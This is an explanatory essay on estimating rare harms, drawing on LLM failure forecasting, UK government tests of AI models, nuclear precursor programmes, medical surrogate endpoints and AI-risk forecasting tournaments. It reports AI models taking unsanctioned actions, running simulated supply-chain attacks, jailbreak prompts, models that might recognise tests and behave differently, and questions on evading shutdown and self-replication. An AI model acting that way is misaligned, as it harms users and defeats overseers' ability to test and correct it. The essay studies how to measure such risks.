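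According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Testing is still useful for moderate failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, which many programs can complete in a day.

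### Forecasting rare responses from ordinary ones

Developers can test a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on thousands of queries at low cost, but users may then send it billions. If 900 test queries produce no harmful response, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.33% by the rule of three, or 300 harmful responses in 90,000 queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extract more information from the same 900 queries by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure. A model can respond differently to the same query each time, so a query that produced a safe response once may produce a harmful one if someone sends it a thousand times. Their method has four steps.

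1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many responses and count, or compute the probability of one particular response directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and keep the ten highest. The score rises with the probability but spreads out the tiny values.
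3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of their rarity. The highest of 900 scores counts as roughly a 1-in-900 score, the second highest as a 1-in-450 score, and so on.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. For 90,000 queries, read off the 1-in-90,000 score and convert it back into a probability.

If *S* is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, the line and the resulting forecast for *n* queries are

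$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad \psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight at the top end.

The table shows an invented example in which testers have measured the first two rows and forecast the others.

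| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.7 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.3 to the score. The forecast is that the most dangerous of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, a far higher rate than any tested query reached.

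The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all queries. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each substance, using a small share as the test set and the rest to represent future use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell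 curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under many sets of instructions. When no instructions in the test set had led to a misaligned choice, the method's forecasts of how often instructions would lead to one were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

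A tenfold error is acceptable for a developer deciding whether to expect one failure or ten thousand. The same error seriously limits a comparison of models A and B, because their annual probabilities differ by exactly a factor of ten and the forecast could easily favour the wrong model.

### When the test set lacks the worst queries

The straight line describes only the kinds of query that the testers sampled. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, but that appears once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, while ten billion prompts in use would include it about a hundred times.

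Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace the errors to three causes. First, chance determines which queries land in the test set, and this noise differs between models only in scale. Second, the true relationship may be curved rather than straight. Third, the test set lacks a rare type of query, which makes the forecast too low. If a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, a better method of fitting the line won't help.

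Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large set that represents future use. They use the small set to forecast the risk in the large set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They also block any change that would make the forecast accurate by raising the risk.

In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the new method reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell nearly eightfold. Training the model only to be safer reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the new method reduced it by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. On the toxic prompts, the median reduction was a factor of 3.3, which left the typical error a little more than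 half as large as before.

This method is promising for failures that developers already know how to look for. The training set still has to include the rare kind of query, so the method doesn't help with a danger missing from both the training and the test. It also requires a developer willing to retrain the model, which an outside forecaster can't do.

### Rates per run

Testers can also measure how often an AI system misbehaves while carrying out a whole task. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%).

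In a separate test, run entirely in simulation, the institute compared two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra took a serious unrequested action in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The uncertainty in this comparison depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, the smallest equal number that produces both percentages, Astra's rate would be 4.7 times Sol's, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 15. That would be good evidence that Astra's rate was higher, but the size of the difference would be very uncertain.

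These intervals treat every run as independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If the 122 runs came from ten scenarios, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect would be about 4.4. The runs would then be equivalent to 28 independent ones, and the interval around 8.2% would widen to roughly 2% to 24%. Repeating the same ten scenarios a thousand times would measure the model's behaviour in them very precisely but would not show what it does in an eleventh. Testers therefore need new scenarios as well as more runs to get useful exposure.

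Run-level tests can quickly distinguish between models that predict different rates per run. If the registered forecasts had been 10% for model A and 1% for model B, 10 events in 122 independent runs would favour A by about 230,000 to 1. About 31 runs with no events would favour B by 20 to 1. If the same probabilities applied per year instead, reaching that 20 to 1 ratio would take about 31 years without an event.

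### From a run to a year

An annual forecast of harm needs more than the rate per run. A simple version of the calculation is

$$\text{expected harms per year}=N\times f\times r\times h$$

where *N* is the number of runs in use each year, *f* is the fraction that present a situation like the one in the test, *r* is the rate of unsanctioned actions in that situation, and *h* is the chance that such an action causes the harm.

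Suppose there are a billion runs a year, one in 10 million of them resembles the test, and one unsanctioned action in a thousand causes the harm. With *r* at 8.2%, this gives 0.0082 harms a year, close to model A's 1%. If only one run in 100 million resembles the test, the result is 0.00082, close to model B's 0.1%. The 122 runs narrow *r* to a range of about fourfold, but they don't measure *f* or *h*, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The same test result is therefore compatible with both models' original forecasts.

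Even using *r* this way assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the test, which requires similar inputs and safeguards. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's misuse filters, called cyber classifiers, switched off, so the 29.2% describes the model without a protection that ordinary users would encounter. That could still be the right number for someone worried about theft of the model, but a forecast of harm from the public version would have to account for the filters.

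Opponents who adapt are a harder problem. Unlike the hazards on a road, queries to a language model may come from people searching for ways to defeat its safeguards. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that adversaries do not adjust to the model's responses. If someone finds the one query in 90,000 that works and posts it online, thousands of people may send it the next day. A forecast that correctly estimated how rare the query was could then badly underestimate the harm.

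The test also fails if the system recognises it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so repeating the tests would have given the same false result. If an AI model recognised half of the test runs and never failed in those, its failure rate in use would be twice the measured rate. The measured rate could also be too high, because a model that recognises a simulation might do something there that it would not do where people could be hurt. More runs cannot correct either error, so testers need separate evidence of how often the model can distinguish a test from real use.

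Finally, these tests require a known *N*. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars but not the miles they drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, but not for its competitors, which don't. Counts of real-world AI incidents often lack a measure of use to divide by, too. A registered test of AI harm would need developers to commit in advance to reporting how much people use their systems. Preferably they would break this down by type of task, which would also help to estimate *f*.

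Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to queries as they arrive during use. This would reduce the mismatch between test and use, and a developer could see the highest elicitation probabilities rising before a failure occurred. It would not measure *h*, because a high elicitation probability shows only that a harmful response is likely, and most harmful responses may never lead to a catastrophe.

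## What medicine and nuclear safety show about stand-in outcomes

Testers of self-driving cars can get an answer sooner by counting injuries instead of deaths. When the outcome they care about is too rare or too slow to wait for, doctors and nuclear regulators similarly measure something more common that seems to lead to it. Doctors call this stand-in a surrogate endpoint, and safety engineers call it a precursor. Its use depends on the linking assumption that the rate of the precursor carries information about the rate of the harm.

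### Choosing a precursor

A precursor shortens a test only if it is frequent and the rival models give it clearly different probabilities. Suppose model A gives a precursor a 20% chance of occurring each year and model B gives it 18%. A sequential test with 5% error rates would take about 2,000 years to choose between them, far longer than a test that waited for the harm itself.

Both sides must also be able to agree on whether the precursor happened. Few industries make this as easy as US nuclear power does. According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), the law makes plants report safety failures in a standard format, government inspectors work permanently at each site, and compliance is "virtually absolute". The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes a talk by Tjerk van der Schaaf on blind spots in reporting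 systems, which leave many types of near miss unreported. If reports of near misses double in an industry with such blind spots, the danger may have grown, or staff may just have become more willing to report.

Finally, the precursor must be related to the harm under both models. If B's proponents think the two are unrelated, even a very high precursor count gives them no reason to change their estimate.

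### The time saved

Suppose A puts the chance of the precursor at 20% a year and B puts it at 5%. A year with the precursor favours A by 4 to 1, and a year without it favours B by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19 to 1. Wald's formula then gives an average test length of about 19 years if A's figure is right and 28 years if B's is. For the harm itself, with forecasts of 1% and 0.1% a year, the averages were 188 and 393 years. With ten independent units, the precursor test would take two or three years.

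But this test chooses between two forecasts of the precursor. A's proponents could win it and still be wrong about the harm.

### The limit set by the linking assumption

If every case of the harm begins with the precursor, the annual rate of the harm is roughly the annual rate of the precursor multiplied by the chance that a precursor leads to the harm. A's 1% might come from a precursor rate of 20% and a 5% chance of progression. B's 0.1% might come from a precursor rate of 5% and a 2% chance of progression, or from 20% and 0.5%. In the second case, precursors are as common under B as under A, so counting them can't distinguish the two.

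Suppose the precursor rate is either high (20% a year) or low (5%). A high rate has a probability of 0.8 under A's account of the harm and 0.3 under B's. Let *x* be the likelihood ratio that the precursor record gives for a high rate over a low one. The record depends on the precursor rate and on nothing else about the two models, so its likelihood ratio for A over B is

$$\frac{0.8x+0.2}{0.3x+0.7}$$

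As *x* grows, the 0.2 and the 0.7 stop mattering and the ratio approaches 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

| Evidence for a high precursor rate | Evidence for A over B |
|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 20 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2.66 to 1 |
| Certainty | 2.67 to 1 |

Someone who started at even odds would therefore be at most 73% confident in A, even after a thousand years of precursor data. If the rate is low, the evidence can favor B by at most 3.5 to 1 (0.7/0.2).

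A ratio of 3.5 to 1 in favour of B is still useful because it provides as much evidence as 138 years without the harm. Instead of 331 more years without the harm, B would need 193 to reach 20 to 1, though 193 years is still longer than a human lifetime.

Precursor data alone can reach 20 to 1 in either direction only if a high rate has a probability of at least about 95% under A and at most about 5% under B. Proponents who are that confident should say so in the registration. Others could register several precursors. Three that each reached the limit of 2.67 to 1 would together favour A by 19 to 1 if they were independent under each model. Precursors with a common cause would add much less.

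The registration therefore has to include the 0.8 and the 0.3 as well as the forecasts of the precursor. Otherwise, if the precursor results go against B, its proponents can decide afterward that the precursor was never closely linked to the harm.

### The heart drug trial

In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to heart attack survivors whose hearts produced extra beats. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs reduced the extra beats. These beats looked like an excellent stand-in for death because a portable monitor could count them in a day.

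The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats improved survival. The investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and only then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The stand-in outcome had therefore already improved in the patients who entered the trial.

After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on the drugs encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the American College of Cardiology's summary of the results, concludes that doctors should abandon treatment designed solely to suppress these irregular heartbeats.

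*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a follow-up study in which the investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that study early too, because of deaths soon after patients began taking the drug.

Doctors had been right that people with more extra heartbeats died more often, but they wrongly assumed that a drug which removed the extra beats would also remove the danger. The drugs evidently had another effect on the heart, which the beat count didn't measure.

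### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate would have to do to replace the true outcome in a trial. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually turn this into four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
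3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the true outcome.

With *T* for the true outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment, the fourth condition is

$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$$

The heart drugs failed this condition badly. Treated patients died more than twice as often as those on placebo, even though they had fewer extra heartbeats, which suggested they would be safer.

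The fourth condition is also the hardest to check. Researchers need data on the true outcome, so they have to run at least one of the long trials that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Even then, a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that has a different side effect.

In a test of A against B, the choice of model takes the place of the treatment. The fourth condition then requires both models to imply the same rate of harm for any given rate of precursors. Suppose both sides agree that one precursor in 20 becomes the harm. A's 1% then implies a precursor rate of 20% a year, and B's 0.1% implies 2%. A sequential test of those two rates would take about 9 to 17 years, and its result would apply fully to the harm. The limit of 2.7 to 1 arises only when the two sides disagree, or are unsure, about how often a precursor becomes the harm, which is usually the case in disputes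 about catastrophes.

A single surrogate rarely captures every way a treatment can affect the outcome, so in 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several short-term outcomes into a surrogate index. Researchers fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones, using older data that include both. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for treated and untreated people. The estimated effect is correct if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the outcomes in the index and the old relationship still holds in the new experiment.

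Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job training programme in California. With employment data from the first year and a half, researchers could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for all nine years of data.

The index's formula can be fitted to past data only if the long-term outcome happened often enough, which rules out a catastrophe that has never occurred. Nuclear engineers faced nearly the same problem and instead used a model of how accidents unfold.

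### From an incident to a chance of core damage

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. That summer the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each incident at a US reactor came to damaging the core. Reviewers had recommended a similar programme a year earlier.

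NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method. Contractors first screen the reports plants file. Analysts then enter the remaining incidents into a computer model of the plant, which traces how an accident could develop as each safety system works or fails. They treat the failures that happened as certain and leave every other failure at its usual probability. The model gives the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that such an incident would end with a damaged core.

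Sometimes a plant discovers broken safety equipment before anything has gone wrong. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over the whole time it was present. Whether the event is a fault like this or an actual incident, it normally counts as a precursor if the calculated probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2024, plants filed 165 reports. Screening removed 141, and nine of the other 24 were precursors, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

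An incident at the Beaver Valley plant in July 1978 illustrates the calculation. An electrical fault shut down the reactor, and about four minutes later the plant lost its outside power supply. Both emergency diesel generators started, but one failed. The programme put the conditional probability of core damage at 0.6%. Its models have many branches, but a simplified example with two invented inputs shows the method. A 6% chance that the other generator would also fail, multiplied by a 10% chance that the crew would not restore power in time, gives the same 0.6%.

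Such incidents are rarer now but still happen. The Duane Arnold plant in Iowa lost its outside power in 2020, and the programme estimated the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000. That was the first precursor above 1 in 10,000 since 2012 (Thaggard, 2021, *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*).

An incident with a 0.6% chance of core damage counts as 0.006 of an accident. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain that adding up these fractions gives an approximate expected number of accidents:

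$$E[\text{core damage accidents}]\approx\sum_i \text{CCDP}_i$$

Each observed precursor has a conditional core damage probability (CCDP). Adding the CCDPs and dividing by the reactor-years of operation gives an estimated annual rate of core damage per reactor, even for a period with no accidents.

### The totals against the accidents

The NRC lists every significant precursor since 1969 except the Three Mile Island accident. The 41 events from 1969 to 1979 add up to about 1.00 expected accidents, and the 16 since then add up to about 0.06. US reactors had one core damage accident in the earlier period and none in the later one.

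The match is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the method is accurate. At 95% confidence, one accident is compatible with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. By the rule of three, the absence of accidents since 1980 is compatible with any expected number up to about 3, roughly 50 times the programme's total. The method could be wrong by a factor of five for the 1970s, and by much more since, without this being detectable from the accident record.

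The total for the 1970s also depends mostly on two incidents, which make up 70% of it. At Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The programme gave the fire a 40% chance of causing core damage, and gave a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco a 30% chance. An analyst who halved both figures would cut the expected number of accidents by about a third.

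The same thing happened from 2015 to 2024, when the NRC found 74 precursors and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If all 74 had been equally serious, the standard error of the total would be about 12%. Because two events account for so much of the risk, it is at least 46%. Precursors are far more frequent than accidents, but serious ones are still rare, and most of the information about the harm comes from them.

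Worldwide figures allow a slightly stronger check. Regulators commonly ask for a core damage rate of no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year at newer plants. Wheatley and colleagues note that if this rate had applied everywhere, the world's 15,000 reactor-years of operation should have produced 0.15 core damage accidents. There were five, counting Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and three reactors at Fukushima. Even if we count Fukushima once, the chance of three accidents at that rate would have been about 1 in 2,000. This is good evidence that the average rate over the whole history of nuclear power was higher than 1 in 100,000, but weaker evidence about today's plants, because operators made many improvements after each accident.

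Precursors can also miss risks, as Fukushima shows. Wheatley and colleagues made rough estimates for Japan, South Korea and India, listing the 2011 tsunami's contribution separately. Without the tsunami, the precursors imply about 0.4 core damage accidents over 2,800 reactor-years. One accident would not be very surprising at that rate, but Fukushima involved damage to three cores at once. Incidents at single reactors, mostly pump and valve failures, gave little information about the risk of a wave disabling several reactors together.

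### Where the linking assumption is hidden

The conditional probabilities come from models, which may be incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's models had not captured 30% of the notable precursors from 2000 to 2010. Analysts can add a missing failure to a model only after it has happened.

In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The programme later gave the incident a 0.1% chance of core damage. Eighteen months after the incident, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the situation and the core melted. One accident doesn't show that 0.1% was too low, but the outcomes differed largely because of what the operators understood, which is much harder to model than a valve failure.

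It is also unclear how to count the Three Mile Island accident itself. The NRC gives it a probability of 100%, which would double the total for the 1970s. Wheatley and colleagues think this overcounts, because the valve could have closed, and the same circumstances would not lead to an accident every time.

Trends are also unreliable when the rules change. After 1981 the programme changed its models and selection criteria so often that Sattison considers it inappropriate to read overall risk trends from its reports. A simple count of precursors would also not have shown an earlier improvement. Sattison reports 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and an estimated core damage rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 there were 58 precursors, more per calendar year than before, but the estimated rate was 14 times lower because the incidents were less serious.

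The NRC is more confident that safety has improved, though it says precursor data should be only one input to that judgement. It acknowledges that its early calculations may have exaggerated some risks and its early screening probably missed some precursors. A registered test would therefore have to keep the screening rules and models fixed throughout, or apply any new version to all the old incidents.

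For a test of A against B, the main advantage of this approach is that it puts the linking assumption in writing. Each side could register its own event tree before the test, with a probability at every branch. Critics could then find the branch where A and B disagree and perhaps test that part of the system separately. This works much better for a reactor, whose designers know how its parts fit together, than for a war or a pandemic.

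### Near misses on the road

Traffic engineers use near misses because a single junction may go years between serious crashes. One common measure is the time between one car leaving a point on the road and another car reaching it. Two seconds is uneventful, a fifth of a second is a near miss, and zero is a crash. Engineers can film a junction, fit a curve to the smallest gaps, and extend it to zero to estimate how often crashes will happen. This method uses extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues also used to forecast rare responses from language models.

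In a 2006 study, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested this method on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. At seven of 12 sites, the predicted number of crashes fell within the range statistically compatible with past crash records. An accurate method should have succeeded at more sites, especially since the ranges were wide. Much of the error came from the short observation period. They estimated from simulations that three to six weeks of filming would be about as precise as four years of crash counts.

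If they are right, filming is roughly 35 to 70 times faster. But more filming reduces only random error. If drivers who narrowly avoid each other behave differently from those who collide, perhaps because the drivers in crashes never saw the other car, the extended curve will still give the wrong number.

Researchers fitted about 100 American cars with cameras and sensors and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes for every crash. In 2010, Feng Guo and colleagues found no evidence in these data that crashes and near-crashes had different causes. They also found that using near-crashes gave more precise estimates of how much different factors raise the risk of a crash, but biased those estimates downwards. With only 69 crashes, most of them minor, the study could easily have missed a difference in causes, and it provides little evidence about deaths.

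### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw these ratios as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

Critics such as Fred Manuele point out that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. They also doubt that small and large accidents have the same causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had for years taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. That rate mainly reflected slips, falls and similar accidents, and contained almost no information about whether a tower was about to overflow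 with fuel.

A weaker version of the triangle has some support. A 2018 study by Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that US mining sites with more non-fatal injuries were more likely to have a death. This suggests that injury counts can help an inspector decide which mine to visit first. It doesn't show that preventing cut fingers would prevent roof collapses, because a badly run mine may have more of both.

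If the ratio of near misses to serious harms were fixed, anyone could estimate the harms by multiplying the number of near misses by a constant. The Gutenberg–Richter law comes close to this for earthquakes, but Heinrich's ratio for workplace accidents varies with the hazard. A fall from a ladder is much more likely to kill than a cut from a kitchen knife, so a site can halve its injuries by buying safer knives and leave its death rate almost unchanged. Counting each hazard separately avoids this problem, but the test takes longer because each count is smaller.

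## Forecasting tournaments and near-term questions about AI risk

Nuclear engineers can calculate how close an incident came to damaging a reactor because they largely agree on how reactors fail. There is no agreed model of how AI might cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has instead asked people on both sides of the dispute over AI risk which near-term events would change their minds.

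### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier contests. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

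The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

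A 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the 77 years, is about 0.29% a year, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.0016% a year. At those rates, about 1,040 years would have to pass without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the sceptics by 20 to 1.

Neither group thought the rate was constant. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the population or making most lives miserable, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing.

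A rising rate would not make this test much shorter, although it can do so for others. The concerned group gives a quiet record up to 2100 an 80% chance, no matter how it spreads its 20% over the years before then. The sceptics give it 99.88%. Seventy-seven quiet years would therefore favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1. Nobody could record a win for the concerned group either, because even a collapse with survivors would take a million years to meet the definition.

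### What an answer is worth

Participants therefore looked for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour each. Nearly all the questions would resolve by 2030.

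For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the estimate for a no. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is a yes to the crux, consistency requires

$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+(1-P(C))\,P(U\mid \text{not }C)$$

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it did not, she would have to lower her estimate to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%.

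The value of information measures how much Alice expects to learn from the answer. The following formula reproduces the study's published figures:

$$\text{VOI}=H(P(U))-P(C)\,H(P(U\mid C))-(1-P(C))\,H(P(U\mid \text{not }C))$$

$$H(p)=-p\log_{10}p-(1-p)\log_{10}(1-p)$$

Here *H* is the expected penalty, under the logarithmic score, for someone whose probability *p* is correct. Alice's expected penalty is now 0.217. It would be 0.258 after a yes and 0.189 after a no, which average 0.213 when weighted by her probabilities. The value of the question is the difference between her current penalty and that average, about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the full 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum possible value.

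The consistency rule also limits how likely a sceptic can think it is that an answer will greatly raise their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an answer that would raise their estimate to 1%.

### Questions that separate the groups

The groups gave very different forecasts for some events before 2030. The table shows how strongly each answer would favour one group's median forecast over the other's. The last column gives the median value of information as a percentage of the maximum. In the first and last columns of figures, the concerned group's value comes first.

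| Event by 2030 | Chance of a yes | A yes favours the concerned group by | A no favours the sceptics by | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires AI testing before deployment | 80%, 10% | 8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 0%, 0% |
| Four peer-reviewed cases of AI pursuing subgoals such as gaining resources | 65%, 14% | 4.6 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 0%, 0% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.35%, 0.90% |
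| Median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30%, 5% | 6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.43%, 1.15% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2.43%, 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 5.8 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.04%, 0% |

The question about the testing requirement would be an excellent test of which group forecasts AI policy better. By Wald's formula, two or three independent questions like it would be enough, on average, to choose between the groups with 5% error rates. Yet the median participant on each side said that the answer would not change their estimate of catastrophe. Either group could win such a test in 2030 without persuading the other, because neither accepts the linking assumption.

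Six questions had no value to the median participant in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. More than half of the participants didn't see that as relevant to AI risk, and many thought such growth could happen without AI.

The two groups also found different questions most informative. The concerned group cared most about progress on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and about war between major powers. The sceptics cared more about whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely to exist by 2100, and whether an AI had influenced an election without human direction. Evidence that resolved one group's main uncertainties might therefore not change the other's views.

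Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of important new information. That is reasonable, but it makes the question a poor precursor for a registered test. If alignment researchers revised their estimates because their colleagues had, the question could resolve even though the risk had not changed.

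When Rosenberg and colleagues picked the most informative question for each person separately, the median value was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because the best of about three dozen hurried forecasts tends to be one in which a random error made the question look informative.

### The question about autonomous replication

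The most promising question for bringing the groups closer concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment.

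Rosenberg and colleagues considered all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of them, this question, in either its ten-minute or its one-hour version, was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other. The next best question did so for seven.

The participants in the median pair had the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake at 0.20%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the question resolved yes, Yael would move to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it resolved no, Yael would move to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Yael put the chance of a yes at 31.5% and Blake at 15%, which the researchers combined into about 22%.

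Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap should shrink by 5.35% on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 points. The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Directly averaging the two possible gaps gives about 21.7 points, so the expected reduction is about one point by either method.

Even that point depends on Yael having overestimated the chance of a yes. If the chance is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because her two possible estimates average to her present one. If it is 15%, as Blake thinks, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. In general, two people can expect the answer to a question to reduce the gap between them in percentage points only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

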